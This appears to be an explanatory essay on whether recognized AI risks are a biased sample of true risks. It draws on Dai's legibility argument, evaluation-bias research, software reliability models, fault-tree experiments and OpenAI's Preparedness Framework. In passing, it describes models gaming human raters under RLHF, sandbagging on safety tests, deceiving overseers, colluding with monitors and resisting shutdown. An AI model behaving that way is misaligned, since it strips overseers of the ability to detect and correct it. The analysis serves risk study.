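# Whether the AI risks that get recognized are a biased sample of the true risks

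## The claim and where it comes from

Before an AI company releases a new system, its staff look for ways the system could do harm, test for them, and reduce the risks they find until the system looks safe enough. Their decision to release it depends on the risks they know about. According to the claim that recognized AI risks are a biased sample, they tend to miss risks that are harder to measure, further off and more severe than the ones they recognize. If so, a system can pass every check its makers devised and still be much more dangerous than it looks.

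The claim combines two arguments that different people made in 2025 for different purposes. The first is about which problems delay a release, and the second is about which harms leave evidence. The claim also adds steps that neither argument contains.

### How a release decision works

Large developers publish rules for these decisions. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, the policies of companies such as Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA have a common core. They name capabilities that would pose a severe risk, set thresholds for them, and commit the company to holding a model back if it reaches a threshold before suitable protections are in place. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template any company can copy, sets out a risk assessment with three steps, which are identifying risks, analysing them and determining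 whether they are acceptable, followed by mitigation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar. Signatories commit to writing down what counts as an acceptable risk, using that to decide whether to go ahead with a model, and adding mitigations that keep the risk acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, as its chairs explain in a statement on the same site.

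Every later step in the process depends on the identification step. An imaginary company might list two risks for a new chatbot, help with chemical weapons and leaks of private data. Staff test for both, find some of each, retrain the model, and release it after a second test gives results within the company's limits. If the chatbot also gives confident bad advice that does its damage over years of use, the staff won't have tested for it because it wasn't on the list, and the company will have left it out of the total it compared with its limits.

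### Recognized, perceived and true risk

A *recognized risk* is a risk that the people deciding on a release know of and take into account. *Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it happened, however unlikely it is, and *expected harm* is severity multiplied by probability. A certainty of ten deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected harm, but the second is a thousand times as severe.

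*Perceived risk* is the harm that decision-makers expect from recognized risks that still look unsolved. *True risk* is the expected harm from all of a system's hazards, whether or not anyone has noticed them. The *gap* is true risk minus perceived risk.

A list of hazards can be incomplete without being biased. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and its makers find 20. If every hazard had the same chance of being found, the 20 would on average resemble the 80 they missed, and someone who knew that one hazard in five had been found could roughly estimate the total by multiplying by five. If the makers mainly find hazards that show up in a week of testing, the 20 differ systematically from the rest, and multiplying by five gives a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

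A single surprise after a release does not show that the recognized risks were a biased sample. If one hazard out of 100 accounts for most of the expected harm, a random draw of 20 will still miss it four times out of five. Showing bias requires a pattern in what people missed.

### Dai's argument about legible problems

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has written about AI safety for many years. In November 2025 he posted an essay, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk at length. The essay distinguishes *legible* problems, which company leaders and government policymakers find obvious or can at least understand, from *illegible* ones, which are obscure, hard to grasp or in a blind spot that many people share. Dai notes that legibility is a matter of degree, but he treats it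 as yes-or-no for simplicity.

According to this argument, leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem looks unsolved on the information they have. If the unsolved problem is illegible, there is a high risk that they will release the AI anyway, because they see no reason to wait. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings forward the release of very powerful AI, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. For someone concerned about existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), work on highly legible problems then has low or even negative expected value. Work on illegible problems does not have this side effect. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then delay release until someone solves it.

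Dai adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss, and so neglect, the problems that leaders cannot see. This is the closest the essay comes to a claim about sampling, since it implies that the people who might correct a company's list share some blind spots with the people who wrote it. In a follow-up a few days later, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), he listed problems he thinks people overlook, many of them philosophical. He ended by suggesting that it might do more good to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see, and that basing decisions only on the problems they can see is very risky.

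Dai does not claim that illegible problems are more severe than legible ones, or that legible problems are more measurable or nearer in time. He defines legibility by what leaders can see and understand, so a trivial problem can be as illegible as a grave one. His argument requires only that *some* illegible problems are serious enough that the time lost to an early release matters. When a reader asked for examples of legible problems, Dai named "wokeness" for xAI and, for most companies, two extremely serious ones: a model that states a desire for human extinction and a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons.

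The original essay does not include importance in its definition of illegible problems, but it is easy to assume that unseen problems are also grave. Forethought, which interviewed Dai for its podcast in 2026, describes illegible problems as "crucially important issues that aren't on almost anyone's radar".

### The argument that the evidence is biased

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians, academics and investors who wanted governments to delay far-reaching AI rules until strong evidence of harm was available. Without objecting to evidence itself, the paper argues that researchers did not choose their subjects at random, so a policymaker who relies only on existing evidence will systematically neglect certain problems.

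One bias they describe concerns measurement. Their example is social prejudice in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Explicit prejudice is easy to spot, and a developer can fairly easily train a model not to make harmful statements about a demographic group. But the model will still show a subtler prejudice, much harder to detect, in the words and ideas it associates with different people. If the developer measures only explicit prejudice, the problem will appear to shrink.

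People are also more likely to recognize risks with a precedent, because a harm that has never happened leaves no data, however large it would be. Casper and colleagues describe many engineering disasters that followed a long period in which a dam or an oil rig worked normally. During that period, engineers had plenty of evidence of benefits and none of serious harm, and they became less careful.

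They describe further distortions that come from who produces and publishes the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in early 2023. Lawyers advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing attorney may later read the documents out in court. These pressures especially affect the public record. A company may know about a risk that outsiders never hear of, so it matters whose recognition is being discussed.

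The paper also shows that people can know of a risk without fully recognizing it, in the sense of giving it weight in their decisions. In a 2024 letter opposing a California AI bill, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. They had plainly heard of the danger but gave it little weight for lack of data.

Casper and colleagues support the claim with a plausible mechanism and some well-chosen examples, but no quantitative evidence. They did not list risks, score them for measurability and compare the studied ones with the neglected ones. They also wrote about the evidence available to governments, which overlaps with what companies look at but is not the same.

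### Five statements to test

Put together, the claim comes to five statements:

1. Recognized risks are more measurable than unrecognized ones.
2. Recognized risks are nearer in time.
3. Recognized risks are less severe.
4. The *residue*, meaning the risks that remain after companies have solved the recognized ones, is therefore more severe than the original mix.
5. The gap between true and perceived risk grows.

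Casper and colleagues argue directly for the claim about measurability. Their support for the claim about nearness is less direct, because they discuss harms without precedent, and such harms could still arrive soon. A reader who replied to Dai sorted illegible problems into four kinds, only the first of which concerns time: those that will affect only future systems, those that take a long chain of reasoning to follow, those that people miss because they start from a wrong assumption about existing systems, and those that are emotionally or politically awkward.

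Neither source gives an argument that recognized risks are less severe, and the examples already given show that this does not follow from the other statements. Subtle prejudice in language models is hard to measure, but it is present now and far from catastrophic. Help with biological weapons could hardly be more severe, yet by Dai's own account companies hold back releases over it. Measurability, nearness and mildness may still tend to go together, but one would have to count risks to find out.

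The statement about the residue is true exactly when the one about severity is. The statement about a growing gap also depends on how solving the recognized risks affects the others, and on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Even people who accept Dai's distinction disagree about that effect. In a footnote, Dai reconstructs a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that less legible problems can have more legible ones as prerequisites, so making today's models behave may build the knowledge needed to control far more capable ones. In that case, work on recognized risks would also help reduce the unrecognized ones. One of the replies argues the opposite, that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers human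 raters prefer.

### Two objections from the replies

Several readers doubted that open problems stop releases. One called this premise "the halt assumption" and cited Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok's "MechaHitler" incident. Another reader expected competition to push leaders to release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third thought that, with the right incentives, people are very good at not noticing obvious problems, so a problem doesn't have to be obscure to be missed.

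Dai answered that his conclusion still follows if "legible safety problems" is replaced with safety problems "that are actually likely to gate deployment". That is logically valid, but it narrows the argument, because the problems that hold up a release may be few, and if there are none, solving them cannot speed anything up. The objection does limited damage to the claim about biased samples, because that claim is about which risks companies recognize, not how they act on them. But the bias affects releases only to the extent that companies base release decisions on perceived risk. When a company releases a model with a serious unsolved problem it knows about, failure to recognize that problem cannot be the explanation.

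The other objection is that legibility may track importance rather well. The reader who named the halt assumption described a possible world in which the problems leaders understand are mostly the ones that matter, and in which Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from them into "fruitless navel-gazing". The reader did not claim that this is the actual world, and asked for an example of a problem that once seemed obscure and later turned out to be obviously important. Dai replied with a list of problems that philosophers could work on and a comment from a philosopher who thinks they matter and sees little interest in them among AI researchers. The reader then asked whether most of these could wait until after someone has built a human-level AI, provided that it lets people correct it. Dai replied with a link to an earlier comment he had made on unsolved questions in ethics.

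This answer is indirect. It shows that one informed person considers certain neglected problems important, but not whether more important risks tend to be more neglected. The objection is also stronger than it may seem, because fear should draw more attention to severe risks. Another reply suggests that recognition may catch up with time. It attributes to many safety researchers the view that problems become apparent to everyone as systems grow more capable, and that reports of psychosis among chatbot users are an instance of this already happening. The reply's author nevertheless leans towards Dai's more pessimistic view.

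### Why nobody can read off the true risk

Nobody can check the claim directly by comparing the recognized risks with the true ones, because the true risks include hazards that no one has noticed. Laboratory testing does not reveal all of these hazards, because a laboratory always differs from the places where people will use a system.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986. If the chance of disaster on each launch had been one in ten, to use an illustrative figure, the probability of nine successes in a row would have been $0.9^9$, or about 39%. If the chance had been one in a hundred, the probability would have been $0.99^9$, or about 91%. Making the shuttle ten times safer would therefore have made nine successes only a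 little over twice as likely.

Some people would drop the notion of true risk, at least for the most speculative dangers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, hold that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This is a fair reason not to put a figure on the gap between recognized and true risks. It is a weaker objection to the claims about measurability, nearness and severity, which compare groups of risks and don't require knowing the total.

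Researchers can use stand-ins for the true risks. The most concrete is a record of harms that have occurred, which investigators can compare with what developers had said beforehand. Because it includes only past harms that somebody reported, it can reveal neglected everyday harms but almost nothing about an unprecedented catastrophe. Independent experts can also judge harms that have not happened yet, but they may overlook the same risks as the companies, as Dai's remark about researchers and funders implies. A third stand-in comes from older fields such as medicine and spaceflight, where people wrote down their estimates of risk, used the drug or flew the vehicle, and later counted what they had missed. Only in these cases can anyone compare recognized risks with actual ones with some confidence, but the makers of drugs and rockets may err in ways that AI developers do not.

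## What remains after the recognized risks are solved

According to two of the five statements, once a company starts addressing the risks on its list, the remaining risks are more severe as a group than the original set, and the gap between true and perceived risk grows. A small worked example, with fictitious hazards and arbitrary units of harm, shows which assumptions these statements need.

### A system with ten hazards

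Suppose a system has ten hazards, all equally likely to occur. Its makers recognize eight, each with an expected harm of 5, and miss two, each with an expected harm of 30. The missed hazards are therefore six times as severe as the others. The true risk is $8 \times 5 + 2 \times 30 = 100$, the perceived risk is 40, and the gap is 60.

The makers now solve six of the eight recognized hazards completely. Perceived risk falls by 75%, from 40 to 10, while true risk falls by only 30%, from 100 to 70. The gap between them is still 60, because nobody has addressed the two missed hazards. The ratio of true to perceived risk rises from 2.5 to 7, and the remaining hazards have an average expected harm of 17.5, up from 10 before.

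In another system, each of the ten hazards has an expected harm of 10. Its makers also recognize eight and solve six, but the eight they recognize are a fair sample of all ten.

| | True risk | Perceived risk | Gap | Ratio | Mean harm per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sample, before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Biased sample, after | 70 | 10 | 60 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Unbiased sample, before | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.25 | 10 |
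| Unbiased sample, after | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The ratio rises in both systems, and the gap stays the same in both. Only the biased sample leaves a worse residue.

Let $R$ be the expected harm from recognized hazards that still look unsolved, and $U$ the expected harm from unrecognized ones. Perceived risk is $R$ and true risk is $R + U$, so the gap between them is $U$ and the ratio of true to perceived risk is $1 + U/R$. Solving recognized hazards lowers $R$ but doesn't change $U$, so for any starting values the ratio rises and the gap stays the same. A rising ratio is therefore not evidence of bias, and it isn't necessarily bad news. For example, if $U$ is 1 and the system's makers reduce $R$ from 100 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 1.01 to 11 while the system becomes about 92 times safer.

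Solving some hazards raises the average severity of those that remain if the solved ones were milder. This can happen because the list of recognized hazards is biased toward mild ones. It can also happen with an unbiased list if companies start with the easiest problems and those tend to be mild. A company that starts with the gravest hazards on its list works against this effect, but it can only choose among hazards it knows about.

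Dai's argument about early releases holds even if the gap does not grow. Suppose the makers of the biased system will certainly release it if they solve the six hazards, and will release it with probability $p$ if they solve none. The expected harm is 70 if they do the work and $100p$ if they don't, so the work increases expected harm whenever $p$ is below 0.7. With the unbiased sample, the threshold is 0.4. The readers who doubted that open problems stop releases were in effect assuming that $p$ is close to 1, in which case the work reduces expected harm by nearly 30. The calculation treats a withheld release as permanent and ignores the system's benefits, and both simplifications favour Dai's argument.

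### How a fix can widen the gap

The gap between recognized and true risk stays the same if fixes do exactly what they appear to do and have no other effects. Real fixes may not meet either condition.

Suppose the makers apply one broad fix to all eight recognized hazards. According to their tests, the harm from these hazards falls from 40 to 4, but it really falls only to 20. True risk therefore falls by 20, to 80, while perceived risk falls by 36, to 4, and the gap between them grows from 60 to 76. The extra 16 comes from recognized hazards that the makers wrongly believe they have dealt with.

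In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how hidden problems could remain after the visible ones are solved. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for any change that reduces the number of error messages on a dashboard. Developers can earn the money by repairing faults or by making the program fail without an error message. The silent failures still harm customers, but nobody repairs them because nobody sees them.

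Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works the same way. Rewarding a model for what human raters prefer removes the flaws they notice, but it also favours behaviour whose flaws they miss, because that behaviour earns the same approval as good behaviour. In one real case, a system meant to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which made a human observer think it had succeeded. If raters make systematic mistakes, training will select for whatever exploits them, even when the system is neither intelligent nor deceitful.

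A fix can also widen the gap by increasing the number of people who use the system. Suppose that solving six hazards leads the company to offer the system to twice as many people, which doubles the harm from everything that remains. The two remaining recognized hazards go from 10 to 20, and the two missed ones go from 60 to 120. True risk is now 140, higher than before the fixes even though each user is safer, and the gap has doubled from 60 to 120. With an unbiased sample the gap would also double, from 20 to 40, but true risk would be 80, still below where it started.

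*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives an example from flood control. Dams and levees protect a flood plain only in part, but they make people feel safe enough to build there. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than before the dams. The planners knew about floods but failed to anticipate how people would respond to the protection, which is why the paper lists the case among the ways experts become overconfident.

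The remaining possibility is that the fix makes the unrecognized hazards worse. Wentworth made this argument about RLHF in a comment on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, and it worried him more than unfounded confidence leading to an early release. If solving the six recognized hazards raises the harm from the two missed ones from 60 to 80, true risk ends up at 90, perceived risk at 10 and the gap at 80. If that harm rises above 90, the system is more dangerous than it was before the fix.

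His reply does not explain how RLHF would do this, but the earlier essay does. Visible flaws in a model give its overseers some warning that something is wrong, and may lead them to the cause. Once training has removed those flaws, a deeper fault can persist without any warning signs until it causes a catastrophe. On this account, the fix need not create a new fault to do harm, because it removes the evidence of an old one.

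Software engineers face a more ordinary version of the problem when a repair introduces a new fault. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that most methods for estimating a program's reliability assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks from bad ones. They consider this unacceptable for safety-critical programs because there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. The only way they see to regain confidence after a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

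Wentworth supports his view of RLHF with analogies and the example of the grasping hand, but he doesn't measure how much the method fixes and how much it hides. A commenter on the essay objected that it does some of each, and that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing when it can partly work. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible problems whether or not safety researchers help them, and that the researchers' extra effort would rarely make the difference. His answer is about how researchers should spend their time, but the size of the gap depends on the amounts fixed and hidden, which neither side estimated.

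### What narrows the gap

Work on a known problem can also reveal hidden ones. Suppose the makers of the biased system, while solving their six hazards, find one of the two they had missed. True risk falls to 70 as before, but perceived risk is now $10 + 30 = 40$, and the gap has halved to 30. Perceived risk is the same as it was at the start, so an executive who looked only at that figure would conclude that the work had achieved nothing.

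Several replies to Dai describe how this might happen. One reader argued that problems become legible gradually, so trying to solve a half-understood problem helps other people understand it. Another gave the example of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If defences keep failing, this work on a legible problem would give leaders a further reason to be cautious and wait. A third reader thought the best time to work on a catastrophic risk is just before AI systems become dangerous enough to cause it, when the risk is most legible, because researchers can then test their fixes by experiment.

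These arguments, like Wentworth's on the other side, are about what could happen. A team that trains a model to resist jailbreaks might, in the same project, discover a hazard it had never considered and hide another that its tests don't cover. The gap between recognized and true risks would then grow or shrink depending on which hazard is larger.

The gap also narrows if people overestimate the risks they do recognize. The calculations so far assume that the makers judge these risks correctly, but there is good evidence that people often don't. Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. The participants overestimated rare, dramatic causes such as tornadoes and botulism and underestimated common, quiet ones such as diabetes and stomach cancer. They judged homicide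 about as frequent as death by stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

Slovic and colleagues explain this by *availability*, the habit of judging an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind. Their finding does not fit neatly with the claim that people neglect severe risks, because the sensational causes of death got too much attention. A hazard without any precedent can also get too much attention if people find it easy to picture. When biologists in the 1970s pointed out the remote possibility that recombinant DNA research would create dangerous organisms, the most frightening scenarios received the widest publicity, and people discussing them often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

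But availability can also lead people to neglect severe hazards that they find hard to imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining a flood that had never occurred. So when two hazards are equally severe, people may exaggerate the one that makes a good film and overlook the other.

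### Removal in order of detectability

The example with ten hazards was set up so that the makers missed the two worst ones. Ordinary testing can produce the same pattern, even if nobody judges badly, when the severe hazards rarely show up.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a simple model of how this works in software. A program starts with a finite number of faults, each causing failures at random times but at its own average rate. Whenever the program fails, testers find and remove the fault responsible. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures early and be removed first, so faults that rarely cause failures gradually make up a larger share of those that remain.

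If a fault causes failures at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it causes none in $T$ hours of testing, and so remains in the program, is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After 500 hours of testing, the chance that a fault remains is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, if its rate is 0.01 per hour (about one failure every 100 hours), and $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%, if its rate is 0.0001 per hour (about one every 10,000 hours).

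Suppose a fictitious program has 100 mild faults, which cause failures at the higher rate and do 1 unit of harm per failure, and 10 severe faults, which cause failures at the lower rate and do 100 units. Before testing, the expected harm per hour from each group is the number of faults times their failure rate times the harm per failure. After testing, it is that product times the probability that a fault survives testing.

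| Expected harm per hour of use | Mild faults | Severe faults | Total | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 9% |
| After 500 hours of testing | 0.007 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 93% |

The testing cut total harm about elevenfold, but it cut the failure rate much further, from one per hour to one every 130 hours. A team that counts failures will believe the program has become 130 times safer, when it is about 11 times safer. The average failure now does about 12 times as much harm as before. There is also a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) that none of the ten severe faults caused a failure during the test, which would leave the testers with no direct evidence that such faults exist.

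Failure rates in real software do behave like this. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program ran for an estimated 289 units of time, on average, before the next one. After 130 failures, this had risen to 1,054 units, 3.6 times as long, but reaching that point took almost 12 times as much total running time. Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their own work.

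Edward Adams studied faults in IBM's software in 1984 and found that, in some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter such a fault, but if 5,000 customers ran the program continuously, one of them would encounter it about once a year. Adams could calculate these rates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and therefore knew how long they had run the software. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that most collections of fault reports lack this information.

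Adams examined whether customers should install repairs for faults that had not yet affected them. He concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent problems and that people found early. For most faults found later, the typical customer did better to wait for a problem to occur, partly because a repair could introduce new errors.

None of this software research shows that rare faults are more severe. That link was an assumption of the fictitious program, and the change from 9% to 93% depends on it. If severity were unrelated to rate, the faults left after testing would be rarer but, on average, no more severe than the original ones.

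There is some reason to expect a link in systems with good protection. Engineers give critical systems backups, so a serious accident usually requires several failures at once. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear reactor in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to be independent. Their electrical cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five systems. Testing each system separately would presumably not have revealed this shared vulnerability.

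On the other hand, people look hardest for the failures they fear most. If the testers of the fictitious program knew what its severe faults were like and could provoke those failures 100 times as often, the severe faults would have the same 0.7% chance of surviving as the mild ones, and their share of the harm would stay at 9%. Companies follow this approach when they test whether their AI models will help with chemical weapons. It helps testers find rare failures, but only of kinds that somebody has already thought of.

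The model also requires that a fault cause failures at the same rate in tests as in use, and that someone notice them. These conditions may not hold outside the laboratory. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that testers cannot predict it for one setting from results in another. Slovic and colleagues observe that people had long recognized accidents to miners as a harm of burning coal, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. The damage from acid rain was gradual and happened far from where anyone was counting, though it was not rare. For such harms, the relevant $\lambda$ is the rate at which people notice the harm, which may be close to zero even when the harm is constant.

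More testing helps only up to a point. Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testers can show the rate of unsafe failures is below some limit, but the lowest limit they can show in practice is too high for systems such as aircraft electronics. Drug trials have the same problem with side effects too rare to appear among the participants.

### Whether people allow for causes missing from a list

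An incomplete list would do less damage if its users allowed for what it left out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people do this. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to break a possible failure into groups of causes. In this experiment, the failure was a car that would not start.

The full tree had six branches for specific causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups each saw a tree without three of the specific branches. The researchers warned every group that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

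The group that saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the students who saw a tree without the first three branches had fully allowed for what was missing, they would have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. The experimenters also tested professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

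| Group and missing branches | "All other", full tree | "All other", shortened tree | With full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students shifted only 16% of the missing share to "all other" with one shortened tree and 28% with the second. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the diagram left out the starting and ignition systems. An incomplete list therefore hid some causes and made the listed ones look more important than they were.

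Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics allowed for 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. The groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one), so the exact difference means little. But even the mechanics, who certainly knew that ignition systems fail, allowed for less than half of what was missing.

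The estimates in this experiment had to add up to 100, so they didn't measure how likely people thought a failure was overall. A second study repeated the original result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree considered starting failures less likely, from all causes together, than people who saw the full one. This result bears most directly on a release decision, because if a company's staff leave hazards off a list, the people who read it may conclude that the system as a whole is safer.

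If decision-makers made the same partial allowance as these students and mechanics, they would add roughly 10 to 25 for the missing 60 in the example with ten hazards, leaving a gap of about 35 to 50. This is probably optimistic, because everyone in the experiment had at least heard of the missing causes, such as a broken ignition. A hazard that nobody has noticed should be harder to allow for.

Later researchers treated the basic result as established and argued about its cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, which is the availability explanation again. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and count a faulty starter as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To distinguish these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible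 the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people came up with on their own.

A student who knows little about cars would have a fairly reasonable excuse for trusting an expert's list of causes, since the list is evidence of what matters. Mechanics would have a weaker excuse. In a company, trusting a list of risks could mislead the executives who read it but not the staff who wrote it. Failing to think of missing causes would affect both groups.

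One way to allow better for unrecognized risks is to start from how often similar things have failed for any reason. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. An engineer who added up the known causes of failure for a particular dam and got 1 in 3,000 would have good reason to suspect that the list was incomplete, or to explain why this dam was so much safer than others.

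A new technology has no accident record. In a large study of reactor accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, researchers had to estimate the chance of a core melt largely by analyzing possible causes. Three years later, a review committee concluded that the study had certainly understated its uncertainty, but the committee could not say by how much.

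## OpenAI's rule for which risks it tracks

The hazards in those examples were made up, as were the reasons their makers found some and missed others. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published the rule it uses to decide which severe risks to test for. The rule is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its *safety framework*, the kind of policy that METR compared.

A *tracked category* is a risk area that OpenAI tests for and ties to required safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the company's top leaders make the final decision. These people know of many risks they do not track. The rule is therefore mainly evidence of which known risks can formally hold up a release, and weaker evidence of which risks the company has failed to notice.

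### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Most of these words have a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use.

OpenAI counts a risk as *plausible* if someone can identify a chain of causes leading from an AI capability to a severe harm, even if that chain is improbable. A suspected danger does not qualify if no one can describe how it would come about.

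A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or borrow tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI doesn't have to measure the harm itself. For biological weapons, experts wrote tests covering five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. Staff run such tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to measure its full ability.

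A risk counts as *severe* if in at least one plausible scenario it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

A risk is *net new* if people could not have caused the same outcome with the tools available around 2021. The scale, cost and kind of attacker count as part of the outcome. A state laboratory could make a biological weapon long before 2021, but a novice making one would still be net new.

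Finally, a risk is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or if no feasible remedy could then prevent it. The criterion concerns the delay between an event and its harm, not how soon the event might happen, so an attack that no model could assist for another ten years would still meet it. The criterion excludes harms that build up slowly while people can still reverse them.

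A risk must meet all five criteria, so a very severe one that nobody knows how to test for stays off the tracked list.

### Tracked and research categories

In Version 2, OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and *Critical* if it opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

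Staff test for these capabilities at every release the framework covers. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception could extend to a model presenting a "critical risk". Dai's argument assumes that leaders wait, but this exception could allow OpenAI's leaders to proceed without waiting.

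OpenAI also has five *research categories*, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria.

| Research category | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | A report on safeguards against a misaligned model, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Behaving differently in a safety test than in real use | Tests that overcome this, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
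| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Making it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging protections | Safeguards that withstand it, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Meaningfully helping someone to create such a threat | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

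OpenAI promises to develop scenarios of harm for these capabilities, improve its tests for them and share summaries of its findings where feasible. None of these capabilities has its own High or Critical threshold. OpenAI gives two general reasons for leaving a capability in this group: it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against something else.

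The nuclear category shows how much the difficulty of testing can matter. In 2023 OpenAI tracked nuclear threats together with biological and chemical ones. In 2025 it moved nuclear threats off the tracked list, explaining that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also mentioned physical obstacles, such as access to fissile material, that make the scenario less plausible, but a lack of severity cannot be the reason for the change.

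OpenAI also split its older model autonomy category. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list and moved long-range autonomy and replication to research because its scenarios for them were not yet mature enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations, so the list partly reflects how developed the tests for each risk are.

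OpenAI intends the research categories to prepare risks for later tracking, much as Dai recommends making illegible problems legible. A threshold is also hard to enforce without a test, since staff would have no agreed way to tell whether a model had crossed it. These are good reasons to require that risks be measurable, but until a test exists for a severe risk, it has less influence on a release than an equally severe risk that has one.

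### Where persuasion went

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also tracked persuasion. At its Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI wrote that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy.

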